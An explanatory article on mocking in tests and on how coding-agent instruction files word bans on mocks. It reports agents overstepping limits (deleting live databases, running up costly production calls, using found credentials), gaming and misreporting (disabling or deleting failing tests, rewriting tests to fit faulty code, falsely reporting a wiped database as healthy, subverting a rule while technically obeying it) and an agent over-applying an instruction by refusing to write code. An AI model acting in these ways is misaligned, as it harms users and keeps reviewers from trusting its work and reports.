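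A test can start a small web server on the same machine and have the program send its requests there. Schlawack, in *Don't Mock What You Don't Own*, prefers this to replacing the code that makes the requests, because the program then uses its real networking code. The server's answers are still preset, though, and may be wrong.

Some companies and developers provide ready-made servers of this kind. Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* recommends the company's own server, stripe-mock, as closely reflecting the API's behaviour. However, Stripe's description of the tool says that the replies have the right type but may not be realistic, and recommends it only for "basic sanity checks". Enaia's *PaperTiger* goes further by storing data and imitating Stripe's billing cycles. Its developers wanted to avoid the delays, request limits and unpredictable data of Stripe's test accounts, but someone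 has to keep the imitation up to date as Stripe changes.

With recorded responses, a tool saves the real service's replies once and plays them back in later tests. Graves describes Google's version, in which a large test runs against the real services after each change and records the traffic, and smaller tests replay it during development. If the program starts sending a different request, no recording matches and the developer has to record again. A recording can also become outdated without the smaller tests revealing it. It contains only what happened during recording, which is unlikely to include a lost reply after a successful charge.

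A sandbox is a test environment that the provider runs. Stripe's sandbox accepts special card numbers and moves no money. Its test clocks simulate the passage of time, so a developer can see what happens when a payment fails at an annual renewal without waiting a year. The renewal service should have a few tests that use the sandbox.

A service's sandbox doesn't always remove the need for a double. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, card networks don't process payments made in its sandbox, and customers don't receive receipts by default. The tests also need a network connection and an API key, and running too many will reach the request limit. Stripe therefore advises using doubles for routine tests of an application's behaviour and calling the real API only occasionally, to check that its responses haven't changed.

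Other sandboxes simulate less. Sent's *Testing with Sandbox Mode* describes a messaging service whose sandbox checks the request and returns sample data but does nothing more. It never produces delivery errors, and a test can't look up the message it has just "sent". Developers turn the sandbox on separately in each request, so a test that omits the setting sends a real message. If the setting gets into the finished product, the service reports that it has queued each message but delivers none.

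**Contract tests** compare a double with the real interface. Trenk and Bly recommend writing one set of tests and running it against both the fake and the real implementation. For the renewal service, one such test would send two charges with the same key and check that both replies describe the same charge. Running it against both `FakeCards` and Stripe's sandbox would check the assumption that the timeout test relies on.

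In another version, the developer who uses a service writes down which reply each request should produce, and the service's owner checks the real service against that list. Graves mentions Pact and Spring Cloud Contracts as tools for this. The approach suits two teams in one company. A small shop can't realistically expect Stripe to run its tests, so it has to do the checking itself, using Stripe's sandbox.

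Contract tests cover only what somebody thought to include. They can miss small differences like the one in Copes's *Unit tests*, where the real database code returns `null` for a missing book and the fake returns `undefined`, which JavaScript treats as a different value. Keeping a fake accurate also takes ongoing work, and Google advises developers not to write their own unless they can make sure it continues to match the real service.

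### Two schools of testing

Experienced testers disagree about when to use doubles, mostly for objects inside the program. In *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, "classical" testers use a double for the email service but keep the real warehouse object, while "mockist" testers replace both and every other dependency with interesting behaviour.

Mockists have decent arguments for using doubles. If each test runs only one unit, a fault in the warehouse breaks only the warehouse's tests. With real objects, it can also break the tests for orders, deliveries and everything else that uses the warehouse, and somebody has to find the source. Tests with doubles also need less setup, because the doubles have no dependencies of their own. Many mockists care most about design. They write the test for the outermost part first, then use the calls they expect it to make to work out what the next part has to do.

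Classical testers reply that a fault is usually easy to find if people run the tests often, since it is probably in whatever they have just changed. They object mainly that a mockist's test depends on how the program does its work. If a developer reorganises the calls between an order and the warehouse, the test may break even though the customer gets the same whisky. Trenk and Bly illustrate this with a program that sorts numbers. One test checks that the result is in order. Another replaces the sorting functions with mocks and checks that the program called the quicksort method. The second test fails if someone switches to another method that works just as well, and it can't show whether the program sorted the numbers.

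Fowler prefers classical testing but admits that he has tried the mockist style only on "toys", and he knows good developers who are happy with it. Google has more experience with it. When tools for making mocks first arrived there, engineers used them for everything because the tests were so easy to write. Trenk and Bly report that the engineers took several years to realise that these tests needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. Trenk and Bly give no figures, and they attribute part of the trouble to how Google's engineers usually design code, which doesn't suit mockist testing. Their account is still the best evidence here on how mockist testing works at scale, and it favours using real objects inside a program.

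Both schools would replace the payment company and the email service in the renewal example with doubles. They would disagree about the database, and perhaps about some internal parts in a larger program. Enterprise Craftsmanship's *Styles of unit testing* regards mocks as a strong sign of a badly designed unit test, but accepts them in integration tests for an unpredictable dependency that the developer doesn't control. Graves advises against using real third-party services in any automated test.

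Shore's *Testing Without Mocks* comes closest to a ban with a worked-out alternative. Shore builds an "off" switch into the product's own code for dealing with external systems. In the renewal service, the real email component would have a setting that makes it do everything except send. The tests then use production code throughout, but the product has to include code that exists mainly for tests.

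The well-known rule "don't mock what you don't own", which came from the mockists, is narrower than it sounds and still allows a double for the payment company. Needham (2009), in *TDD*, illustrates the problem it addresses with Hibernate, a library for storing data. A developer who mocks Hibernate has to guess which calls are correct, and the test then confirms the guess. The usual remedy is a wrapper, a thin layer of the developer's own code around the library. Trenk and Kennedy (2020), in *Testing on the Toilet*, a series of one-page guides from Google, recommend mocking the wrapper if the real implementation is unusable and no fake exists.

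Schlawack shows the benefit of a wrapper with a program that lists the contents of an online software store. Even the simplest test needs three nested mocks to imitate a web request when the program has no wrapper. Adding one reduces this to a single mock and lets a reader see at once what the test does. In `renew`, `cards` could be a wrapper around Stripe's library.

A reader of the Google guide asked how to test the wrapper. Schlawack recommends keeping the wrapper very simple and testing it separately against a local web server. He breaks the rule himself, most often to simulate timeouts and other errors that are hard to produce.

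Interstellar AI's rule to mock "the edges, not the code you own" sounds like the opposite, but in practice the two rules are close. Its examples of good mocks include Stripe's client library, which the team doesn't own, and its examples of bad ones are all the team's own code. Both rules put the double where the program meets the outside world, but they differ over whether it should replace the library itself or a thin wrapper around it. A coding agent that finds only one of these slogans in its instruction file could take it literally and refuse to mock Stripe's library or the wrapper, depending on the slogan.

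## How do real instruction files draw the line?

Most instruction files don't mention mocks at all. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes used GitHub's code search to count the files that mention tests and mocks:

| File | Total | Mention tests | Mention mocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 112,000 | 102,000 (91%) | 13,000 (12%) |
| copilot-instructions.md | 44,000 | 27,000 (61%) | 7,000 (16%) |
| CURSOR.md | 4,800 | 1,300 (27%) | 200 (4%) |

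No newer count seems to have appeared. The last column includes files that encourage mocks and probably misses bans that use other words, such as "never patch", so it doesn't show how many files ban mocks. The table also leaves out AGENTS.md. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers add guidance on mocking to instruction files, but those who have already done so disagree about what to permit.

### The browser-use rule, clause by clause

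The CLAUDE.md for browser-use, a Python library that lets a language model operate a web browser, contains one of the bluntest bans: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" The ban applies only to tests, so it doesn't cover placeholder output in the product, but "anything" would rule out all five kinds of test double.

The next sentence makes the language model the "only" exception and points the agent to ready-made helpers for scripting the model's replies. The file gives no reason, but presumably the developers wanted to avoid paid calls and varying replies.

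For particular browser situations, the agent should use pytest-httpserver, which starts a small web server on the test machine. The test supplies the page, and a real browser loads it. A separate rule forbids real remote addresses, such as google.com, in tests and again prescribes the local server.

That server is a test double. It is a fake, because it is a simplified but working web server that stands in for the website a customer would visit. Its pages are preset, so it is also somewhat like a stub. It is not a language model, so the file permits something that its first sentence forbids and its "only" exception doesn't cover.

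The developers presumably don't think of the server as a mock, since they seem to use the word for objects that replace parts of the Python program. drsh4dow similarly recommended a test mail server in a chapter called *No Mocks*. On that reading, the rule is consistent and rather good, because it keeps the library, the browser and the network connection real and replaces only what is at the other end.

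An agent that had only the first sentence might test whether browser-use can click a "Buy" button by calling a paid model and opening a real shop. A successful test might then place an order. Claude Code normally loads the whole file, so the risk arises mainly when somebody copies the sentence elsewhere. Hora and Robbes quote the rule only as far as the exemption for the model, so a developer who copied it from their paper would get the ban without the mention of a local server or the warning about real websites.

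In June 2025 the GitHub user pirate published a calmer version of the rule in *Claude Code guidelines for browser-use monorepo parent directory*, a file for the folder that holds all of Browser Use's projects. It tells Claude to use real objects "for everything aside from the llm", and the next item says to use the local server and forbids live addresses. The rule and its exemption are in the same sentence, so people are unlikely to quote one without the other. The file still doesn't list the server as an exception.

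### What the project's tests do

A copy of Browser Use's shared test setup shows how the developers apply the rule. Near the top it imports `AsyncMock` from Python's `unittest.mock` and uses it to build the stand-in for the model. With that setup, a simple test might look like this (`open_page` and `current_title` are invented helpers):

```python
async def test_agent_opens_page(httpserver, browser_session):
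    httpserver.expect_request("/whisky").respond_with_data(
        "<title>Talisker</title>", content_type="text/html")
    llm = create_mock_llm(actions=[open_page(httpserver.url_for("/whisky"))])
    agent = Agent(task="Find the whisky", llm=llm, browser_session=browser_session)
    await agent.run()
    assert await current_title(browser_session) == "Talisker"
```

The test puts a page on the local server and scripts one reply from the model, an instruction to open that page. A real browser then loads the page. If the library misread the instruction, the browser would show a different page or none, and the test would fail.

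The double for the model is called a mock, but strictly it is a stub, since it returns preset replies in order. It rejects calls to functions that the real model class doesn't have, and it checks each scripted reply against the library's output format. When the script runs out, it returns a default reply marking the task complete, with `success` set to true. A test that checked only for that reported success would have the same fault as the hollow sign-up test. The example avoids this by checking the page in the browser.

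The local server also stands in for Browser Use's own cloud service. The tests use the library's real CloudSync component, which connects to that service, but point it at the local server, with authentication off by default. So the tests replace at least the model, the websites and the cloud service.

According to a comment at the top, the setup is meant to ensure that tests never connect to production services. Before every test, it replaces the cloud service's address with one that leads nowhere. If a test's author forgets to supply a local server, the connection fails and no data reaches the live service.

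But nothing in the setup stops a test from opening google.com or calling a real model, so the project relies on the written rule for those. The setup also loads the developer's local settings, which in projects like this often include keys for paid models. An agent that took "always use real objects" to include the model might therefore write a test that works but costs money on every run.

### Five commits

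Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits that added mocks in browser-use. Three concerned the language model, which the rule exempts. The other two appeared to fall outside that exemption.

The five such commits in browser-use don't show that the rule worked, because Hora and Robbes don't report how many agent commits there touched tests. In Home Assistant, a home automation project whose instructions encourage mocks, agents made 61 such commits out of 87 that touched tests, or 70%. Five commits in browser-use would be about the same share (71%) if agents there made seven test commits, but only 10% if they made 50.

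Even a low percentage wouldn't show that the rule caused it. Nobody has compared browser-use with the same project without the rule, and Hora and Robbes don't report when the developers added the rule, so some of the five commits may predate it. Agents also tend to imitate the code around them, so in a project whose tests already use a real browser and a local server, they might mock very little even without the rule.

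The count also misses some doubles because it relies on names, and `httpserver` contains none of the words that Hora and Robbes looked for. If an agent obeys the rule by replacing a mocked web page with one on the local server, the count falls even though the test still uses a double. The new test is probably better, because it runs more of the real program, but the count can't distinguish it from a test with no double.

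The two commits outside the exemption are equally weak evidence that agents ignored the rule, since a developer may have asked for those mocks. Testing whether the rule works would require giving agents the same tasks with and without it. Hora and Robbes leave it to future research to determine whether agents' code reflects the instructions in these files.

### Banning mocks only in end-to-end tests

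Another set of instructions for Claude, which developers copy from one another and adapt, has a narrower rule: "YOU MUST NEVER implement mocks in end to end tests." It still allows doubles in unit and integration tests. A separate rule forbids tests that only test mocked behaviour, and requires Claude to stop and warn the developer about any it notices. The hollow sign-up test would break the second rule but not the first.

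The sentence after the ban makes its scope less clear: "We always use real data and real APIs." That sentence doesn't mention end-to-end tests, so an agent could apply it to a unit test and call a live payment service. Even for end-to-end tests, an agent has to decide whether Stripe's sandbox is a "real API", though most developers would probably be happy with it.

These instructions allow exceptions to any rule, but Claude must first stop and get the developer's permission. An agent that sees that a test would charge a real card should therefore ask before using a mock. This interrupts the developer and helps only if the agent recognises the problem, but browser-use's rule has no procedure for exceptions.

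The two rules also conflict on the end-to-end tests in Debbie O'Brien's AI course, which replace only the model. Browser Use's exemption would allow this, but the end-to-end ban would forbid it.

The wording probably comes from Jesse Vincent, a programmer whose instructions other developers have borrowed. In *Basic Claude Code* (2025), Harper Reed writes that he "stole" his CLAUDE.md from Vincent, and he then personalised it. Vincent kept changing the original, so copies made at different times can contain different rules. In *how im using coding agents in september 2025* (2025), he links to the then-current version and mentions that recent updates had made Claude less inclined to start coding too early. Neither post quotes the rule about mocks, so they don't establish when Vincent wrote it or whether he had first tried a broader one.

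Reed's post also recommends a different kind of mock, which seems to be a temporary version of the product's own code. He has the agent write a test and a mock first, then asks it to "build the mock to be real". He calls this the most effective counter to hallucination he has found. Willitzer and others ban placeholder code to prevent much the same thing, but Reed expects the mock and has already planned to replace it. An agent following a literal ban on placeholders couldn't write the mock that Reed's method starts with.

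Later instructions associated with Vincent explicitly accept mocks. Willison's *Superpowers* reports that Vincent released a collection of his techniques as a Claude Code plugin in October 2025. A testing guide that appears to come from that collection, *testing anti patterns*, describes mocks as "tools to isolate, not things to test". It advises developers to understand a dependency before mocking it, mock as little as possible and copy the real interface completely. This advice is compatible with a ban limited to end-to-end tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Vincent changed his mind.

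The guide also lists warning signs, some more useful than others. One is that nobody can explain why a mock is needed, which probably does mean something is wrong. A less reliable one is that a test fails when someone removes the mock. An agent that took this sign literally would discard the timeout test for the renewal service, which is a good test but has no way to lose a reply on purpose without `FakeCards`.

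### Files that ask for mocks

Hora and Robbes report that Home Assistant's instructions for GitHub Copilot include "Mock external APIs - Use fixtures with realistic JSON data". The project connects to so many devices and online services that its contributors can't have them all available for testing. The instruction covers where to use a double and what it should return, but not how to obtain realistic data, and an agent could easily invent some. Replies recorded from the actual device would be safer.

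One agent commit there added the names `FAKE_STATIONS` and `mocked_stations`. Judging by its name, `FAKE_STATIONS` is a list of invented stations, which is ordinary fixture data. If so, Hora and Robbes count some things as mocking that hardly any developer would want to ban.

Apache Superset, a tool for exploring data and building dashboards, takes mocks for granted. Its AGENTS.md advises agents to use `MagicMock()` for objects that hold settings and to avoid `AsyncMock` in synchronous code, where a function returns its result directly. The advice about `AsyncMock` prevents a nasty mistake. Calling a function on an `AsyncMock` normally returns an object that the program must wait for, not the answer itself. Suppose synchronous code contains this line:

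```python
if cards.is_paid(order): ship(order)
```

If `cards` is a plain `AsyncMock`, the program ships the order even when the mock's return value is set to `False`, because the program doesn't await the call and Python treats the resulting coroutine as true. Browser Use can safely use `AsyncMock` for its model because its library awaits the model's replies.

`MagicMock` has a similar weakness. Unless the developer restricts it, it returns another mock for any setting the test hasn't defined, so a misspelled name may go unnoticed. One line in Browser Use's setup guards against this kind of fault by giving the model's name as text, with the comment "Ensure this returns a string, not a mock". A ban on mocks gives no guidance on such details, which an agent needs wherever it is allowed to mock.

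Developers also publish testing rules as skills, which are instructions an agent can load when a task needs them. One skill, *testing-guidelines*, has an equally emphatic rule that appears to contradict the one in browser-use's file: "ALWAYS mock third-party network services." In practice the two rules overlap, since both keep tests away from other companies' servers. Whether a local server would satisfy both depends on whether the agent counts it as a mock.

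*Python Testing Guidelines*, by the developer alexismanuel, forbids everything in `unittest.mock` but requires the agent to write test doubles by hand, as "dummy classes" that inherit from the real ones. Meszaros would call most of these stubs or fakes, because his dummies do nothing. Inheritance keeps a double close to the real class, but any method the agent forgets to override keeps its real behavior, so an incomplete double for an email service could send real emails.

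These rules would have different effects on the renewal service's tests:

| Instructions | Stand-in for the payment company |
|---|---|
| Browser Use | A local server, but no mock object in the program |
| End-to-end ban | A double in unit and integration tests, the real API in end-to-end tests |
| Home Assistant | A double that returns realistic data |
| *testing-guidelines* | Always a double |
| alexismanuel | A hand-written class that inherits from the real one |

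Home Assistant's rule and *testing-guidelines* would allow `FakeCards`, and alexismanuel's rule would too if `FakeCards` inherited from the real class. Browser Use's rule would forbid it, but a developer could move the same few lines of logic into a local server and still test whether a lost reply leads to a double charge.

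## What happens when an agent applies the ban too widely?

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a written ban on mocks led a coding agent to refuse a test or call a live service. Developers often complain that agents mock too much, and sometimes that they damage live systems, but no developer appears to have publicly quoted a ban, named the model and traced the problem to the rule. The seven failures below are therefore predictions based on what the rule would require if an agent took it literally. A few resemble things that agents have done in other circumstances.

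The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the failures are rare. Hora and Robbes found that few instruction files mention mocks. People who complain about an agent also seldom paste in their instruction file, and they are unlikely to complain about a test the agent never wrote. Still, agents may usually interpret the ban sensibly, in which case there is little to report.

### Seven predicted failures

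Suppose the renewal service's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Never use mocks", with no exceptions. A developer asks an agent to test renewals, including what happens when the payment company's reply gets lost.

The agent could refuse to write a test that needs a stand-in for the payment company, because the file forbids stand-ins. A reviewer would then see a change to `renew` with no new test, and perhaps a sentence in the agent's report that gives the ban as the reason. Agents have over-applied at least one other standing instruction. In the Hacker News thread *Regression*, a user of Claude Managed Agents describes an instruction to check for malware, which the system attached to every file the agent read. Even after concluding that a file was harmless, the agent would take the instruction to mean that it must not write any code, and the user paid for every session that ended this way.

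Or the agent could use the real payment company:

```python
def test_renewal_charges_card(db):
    cards = PaymentClient(os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"])
    renew("sub-due-today", db, cards, SystemClock(), SmtpMailer())
    assert db.get("sub-due-today").paid_until > date.today()
```

An agent that applies the ban too widely may write a payment test with no test doubles. A reviewer who likes integration tests might approve of it, but if `PAYMENT_KEY` holds a live key, every run charges a card and sends an email. The code looks the same with a test key, so the reviewer would have to check the machine's settings or the payment company's list of charges to know which key the test uses.

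If the machine has no key, the agent could keep the test and add a condition above it:

```python
@pytest.mark.skipif("PAYMENT_KEY" not in os.environ, reason="needs payment key")
```

The testing tool then skips the test wherever the key is missing, probably including on the machine that checks proposed changes. The run still succeeds, and the reviewer has to notice "1 skipped" in the summary. NessimBenA's rules would have the agent ask for the missing key instead, which is much better unless the developer replies with the live key.

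Agents sometimes disable tests that need real systems. In *Claude Code*, an article about keeping broken code out of a project, the software architect Chris Richardson quotes Claude proposing to "disable the integration tests temporarily" so that it could save its changes. Another time, Claude called such tests "not critical for the core functionality". Richardson doesn't mention a ban on mocks, but an agent might avoid difficult dependencies this way more often if it also couldn't use a double.

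Fourth, the agent may test only what the real service readily does. Stripe's sandbox will decline a card on request, but a test can't make it take a payment and then lose the reply. The agent therefore tests a successful renewal and a declined card, and omits the case that could charge a customer twice. Python Basics accepts mocks partly because they are sometimes the easiest way to produce an error. A coverage report would show that no test had run the retry branch inside `with_retry`. But the line in `renew` that charges the card would count as covered, so a reviewer who looked only at `renew` would see nothing wrong.

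The agent might also remove doubles that already work. Suppose the developer asks for a small correction in a test file that contains `FakeCards`. The agent treats the fake as a breach of the rule, deletes it, and then either deletes the timeout test or rewrites it to use the sandbox, where the reply always arrives and the test passes without checking retries. To a reviewer this looks like tidying, because the change has a lot of deleted lines and a note such as "remove mocks per CLAUDE.md", and the number of tests may stay the same.

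If the agent thinks the ban covers only test files, it could move the pretence into the product:

```python
if os.environ.get("TESTING"): return Charge(customer, amount)   # in PaymentClient
```

The tests now use the real `PaymentClient`, so a reviewer who reads only the tests will find no test double. But if somebody leaves `TESTING` set on the live server, the company will renew every subscription for free. A testing guide on skills.sh warns against a milder version of this problem, in which a `Session.destroy()` method exists only for tests and is dangerous if the live program calls it.

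Glama's *AI Development Rules*, a file written to stop agents from using mock data, recommends such a switch. Its example is a function that reads the status of a Nest home device. When `NEST_DEVELOPMENT_MODE` is on, the function returns an error message stating that no real devices are configured. The message contains no invented data, so it fits the file's purpose, but the product now contains a setting that stops it from working. Shore's "off" switch for external systems is a more careful version of the same idea. An agent that improvises a switch mid-task is unlikely to design it as well.

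Finally, the agent could write `FakeCards` but name it `LocalPaymentGateway`, so a reviewer searching for "mock" or "fake" would miss it. If the double is good, the only harm is a less clear name, but an inadequate double becomes harder to catch. There is some precedent for an agent following a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes requiring Claude to reread a second file of instructions and then confirm this in a fixed sentence. The user later realised that Claude had begun to subvert the rule while technically obeying it.

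### Harm from live services

Agents have caused trouble by using live services, but none of the accounts below mentions a ban on mocks, and nobody is known to have blamed one.

A Replit user reports in *Critical bug* that the agent sends real emails when it tests an app's sign-up page. It invents addresses such as name@test.com, and the app sends each one a confirmation through the user's own account with Amazon's email service. The mailboxes don't exist, so the messages bounce. Email providers treat many bounces as a sign of spam. The user worried that Amazon would eventually block the account, but did not report that it had.

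The agent in that case was running an end-to-end test with every part real, as the strictest bans require. Replacing the email service with a spy would have prevented the bounces. So would real mailboxes set aside for tests, which the user suggested Replit provide.

*Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges* is another Replit user's account of building a travel app as a learning project. The agent recommended Amadeus, a company that sells travel data, and then suggested moving from Amadeus's test environment to production "for better results". The user supplied the production keys, partly to find out whether the test environment lacked data that the app needed. The agent got stuck in a loop of errors and made nearly 90,000 production calls, most of which failed.

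The user estimated the charges at about $2,000, or roughly two cents a call. Amadeus charges for calls beyond a free allowance, and the user received no warning when the allowance ran out. The agent also often said it was using the test environment when it was using production, and vice versa. In a later post, the user had still not received a bill, so the $2,000 may never have been paid.

A ban on mock data could lead to the same outcome. Sandboxes often return sample data, and an agent might decide that this counts as mock data and that it must use production instead. But the Amadeus case didn't require such a rule. It happened because the agent kept running into problems and the user trusted its advice.

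A project that uses doubles almost everywhere can still have one live connection that nobody remembers. In *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, Pan describes an unnamed team whose agent rehearsed a procedure for overdue accounts. The agent had a mock Stripe account and invented users, but its email tool had a live key. A developer had added the key two sprints earlier because the email sandbox allowed only five messages an hour, and had then forgotten about it. One address in the test data belonged to a real former customer, who received a polite demand for payment and replied three minutes later. The agent couldn't tell that the email was real, because an email tool looks the same to it whether or not it delivers messages.

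The largest losses have involved databases, mostly outside testing. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a freeze on changes, Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an agent in Cursor deleted the live data and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves rental businesses, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

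Two incidents from 2026 are more relevant to a rule about real dependencies, because in both the agent treated a live database as disposable. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes the company's own accident. The agent was using a tool called Prisma to compare a database's planned structure with its actual one. For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for both the actual database and the shadow, so Prisma wiped the live database.

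Just before running the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that the live database was completely healthy. The first customer to log back in, 72 seconds after the command, got a new account because the old one no longer existed. The agent had taken the live database's password from a settings file left over from earlier debugging. Wisp writes that without that file, the command would have run on a local database and done no damage.

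In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a Claude Opus 5 agent made the same mistake with the same Prisma command and dropped all 22 tables of a personal project. That developer had given the agent access to the live database, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A rule such as "always use real databases" is good advice if "real" means the same database engine in a disposable container, but terrible advice if it means the live database that holds customer data. Wisp's agent presumably knew the difference and still passed the wrong address. cc-safe-setup, a collection of safety checks for Claude Code, lists a case closer to the predicted failure, in which Claude loaded a settings file with the live database's address and ran tests that wiped the database. The entry is a single second-hand line and doesn't include the project's instructions, so it doesn't explain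 why the tests were using a real database.

### When agents mock anyway

The better documented problem is that agents use test doubles after being told not to. In *VibeTDD Experiment 4.4*, Matlakhov asked Claude Code for tests that would write data to a real MongoDB database, already running on his machine, and read it back. Claude had trouble configuring Spring Boot, the project's framework, and delivered tests with a mocked database "to avoid the complexity". Those tests could not check whether the program stored its data correctly, which was the purpose of the exercise.

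Claude also changed tests to match faulty code, sometimes turning a check that an error occurs into a check that it doesn't. Explicit instructions to stop when something went wrong had no effect. When Matlakhov asked for an explanation, Claude replied that persistence is "hardcoded into its operation model". He accepts this, though a model's account of its own design is poor evidence. More usefully, he also observed that Claude kept to the request when it had a working test configuration to copy.

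Matlakhov had asked for a real database in the task, which isn't quite the same as a standing ban. A closer case is the user in *Feedback on Claude’s tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations* who forbade mock data and kept finding it. The company Nango saw something similar when it used the OpenCode agent to build 200 connections to other companies' services. When a service refused access, the agent sometimes wrote the reply it thought the service would have sent and carried on.

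A ban on mocks could make some agents too strict and leave others unaffected because it removes one way around a difficult dependency without removing the difficulty. The agent still has to finish the task and, usually, get the tests to pass. If it can't reach the payment company, it can't satisfy the request, the ban and the tests all at once. It may break the ban and write a mock, keep the ban but give up on the test by refusing or skipping it, or try to satisfy both the ban and the test by making a live call. Which it does could depend on small things, such as whether there is a key in the settings file.

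Richardson, for example, reports setting up a check that rejected any change containing disabled tests. Claude responded at least once by proposing to delete the test files. In another case, tests that read messages from Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, kept failing. Claude suggested removing the Kafka part "for now" and checking only that the program had saved its data. A reviewer would have found no mocks or disabled tests, but the tests would no longer have covered Kafka.

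If this explanation is right, a ban should work best where the real dependency is easy to run, and go wrong in both directions where it isn't. Matlakhov's experience with the working configuration fits this, but it is one developer's impression of a few runs. The explanation is also another reason not to judge a ban by counting mocks, because the count falls equally whether an agent deletes a hollow test or replaces it with a good one.

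### A misleading test against a live call

A hollow test causes harm only if the code is wrong, and the harm comes later. *The Integration Test Mirage* (2026) describes a scenario in which a program exports data from a service that returns it one page at a time. The mock returns all 200 test records in one reply, so the tests pass even though the program never requests a second page. A week after release, a customer reports an export with 200 records instead of 14,000. The developer can fix the program and run the export again, but the customer may already have used the incomplete file.

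Most of the seven predicted failures leave code untested. A missing or skipped test is arguably less harmful than a hollow one, because anyone who looks can see that the test isn't there. A live call, however, does damage during the test itself, even if the code is correct, and does it again on every run.

Pan suggests judging each call by whether anyone can undo it. Pan counts emails, public posts and card charges as irreversible, though a company can at least refund a charge. Reading from a database changes nothing. This test is a sensible start, but it leaves out cost. The Amadeus calls were apparently just requests for travel data, and they still cost $2,000.

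Some invented figures show how the two risks compare. Suppose one hollow test in 20 hides a fault that reaches customers, and each such fault costs $500 to find and repair. The average hollow test then costs $25. A live test that charges $30 to a card takes $600 if the agent runs it 20 times during a task, before any refunds. With these figures, a ban would have to prevent more than 24 hollow tests for every live test it caused:

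$600 ÷ $25 = 24

Nobody has measured either number. Hollow tests are clearly common, while live calls caused by a ban are so far hypothetical, so the ban could easily do more good than harm. The averages also leave out rare disasters, which can happen with or without the ban. A live test might wipe a database, and a hollow test might miss a fault that charges 10,000 customers twice, which would cost far more than $600.

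The comparison depends most on what the agent can access. Without live keys or a route to the live database, even an agent that takes "never mock" completely literally can't charge a card, and the main harm of the ban is untested code. An agent that works beside a forgotten settings file, as Wisp's did, can do a lot of damage with or without a rule about mocks.

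## What do model makers advise about forceful rules?

Model makers now mostly advise developers to write fewer forceful rules and to explain the ones they keep. Anthropic and OpenAI give this advice in their prompting guides for particular models. Much of it is about the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, so applying it to a line about mocks in a CLAUDE.md file takes some inference.

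### Overtriggering on tools

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its general guide to its current models, gives the plainest warning about emphatic instructions. Developers often added these instructions when their models neglected a skill or a tool such as web search. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more responsive to the system prompt than their predecessors, so the same instructions may now cause overtriggering, in which a model follows an instruction in situations it wasn't meant to cover. For example, an agent told that it MUST search the company's documents before discussing prices might search them even when asked only to calculate 10% of $50.

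Anthropic advises developers to "soften any aggressive language". Its guide suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

The softer version keeps the word "when" from the original, so its scope is the same. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also recommends narrowing the scope, by replacing instructions to use a tool by default with instructions to use it when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem. It also recommends removing "If in doubt, use [the tool]", which likewise makes the model use the tool too often.

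Anthropic gives no measurements for this advice. It also tells readers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to retest it before applying it to another. This matters here because both models are fairly old. The guide's list of current models starts with Claude Fable 5.2 and doesn't include Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's guides for two models released in between describe similar trouble with old instructions, though they don't repeat the warning about emphasis. According to *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the results worse. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions such as "use a subagent to verify", because the model checks its work anyway and the instruction makes it check too much.

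Anthropic has also cut back its own rules. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), staff member Thariq Shihipar reports that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". One deleted rule was to write no comments (notes in the code for human readers) by default, and never one longer than a short line. Anthropic knew that the rule was wrong for some code, such as a complicated section that needs a longer explanation, but accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new instruction is "Write code that reads like the surrounding code".

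This is decent evidence that newer models don't need most of those rules, at least for whatever Anthropic's evaluations measure. Shihipar doesn't report that the scores rose, so it isn't evidence that the rules did much harm. The comment rule also gives some support to developers who ban mocks, because Anthropic too chose a rule it knew was too broad when it couldn't trust a model's judgement.

### What a reason adds

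In its guide, Anthropic recommends explaining why an instruction matters. It gives "NEVER use ellipses" as a less effective instruction. The more effective version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't know how to pronounce ellipses, so Claude should never use them. Anthropic adds that "Claude can generalize from the explanation."

It doesn't elaborate, but from the reason a model can infer that it should avoid more than the one banned punctuation mark. Tables, arrows and long web addresses, for example, also sound bad when a machine reads them aloud.

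It can also infer where the rule stops. Suppose the user asks the same assistant to save this line of JavaScript in a file:

```javascript
const paidOrder = {...order, status: "paid"};
```

The three dots copy the details of the existing order into a new one. A model given only the ban might avoid them and write clumsier code, while a model also given the explanation could work out that the file won't be read aloud.

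Neither inference follows from the ban alone, because it could have several reasons. The developer may think ellipses look hesitant in formal letters, in which case they are fine in tables and web addresses. Or users may have been mistaking them for a sign that the answer is incomplete, in which case an ellipsis inside a quotation would be harmless.

The better version still contains "never". Anthropic both removed the capitals and added a reason, so the example can't show how much each change contributes. It does show that Anthropic accepts an absolute rule with a good explanation.

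Anthropic's guide to a newer model, Fable 5, gives the same advice. Anthropic writes that the model tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request, because it can then connect the task to relevant information instead of guessing. The sample prompt includes the larger task, who it is for and what they need the result for. Anthropic again gives no figures.

### Absolute words and decision rules

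OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to "avoid unnecessary absolute rules" and notes that older prompts often relied on ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only". It advises keeping these words for "true invariants" (rules that hold in every case), such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For judgement calls, like when to search, use a tool or ask the user a question, OpenAI prefers decision rules.

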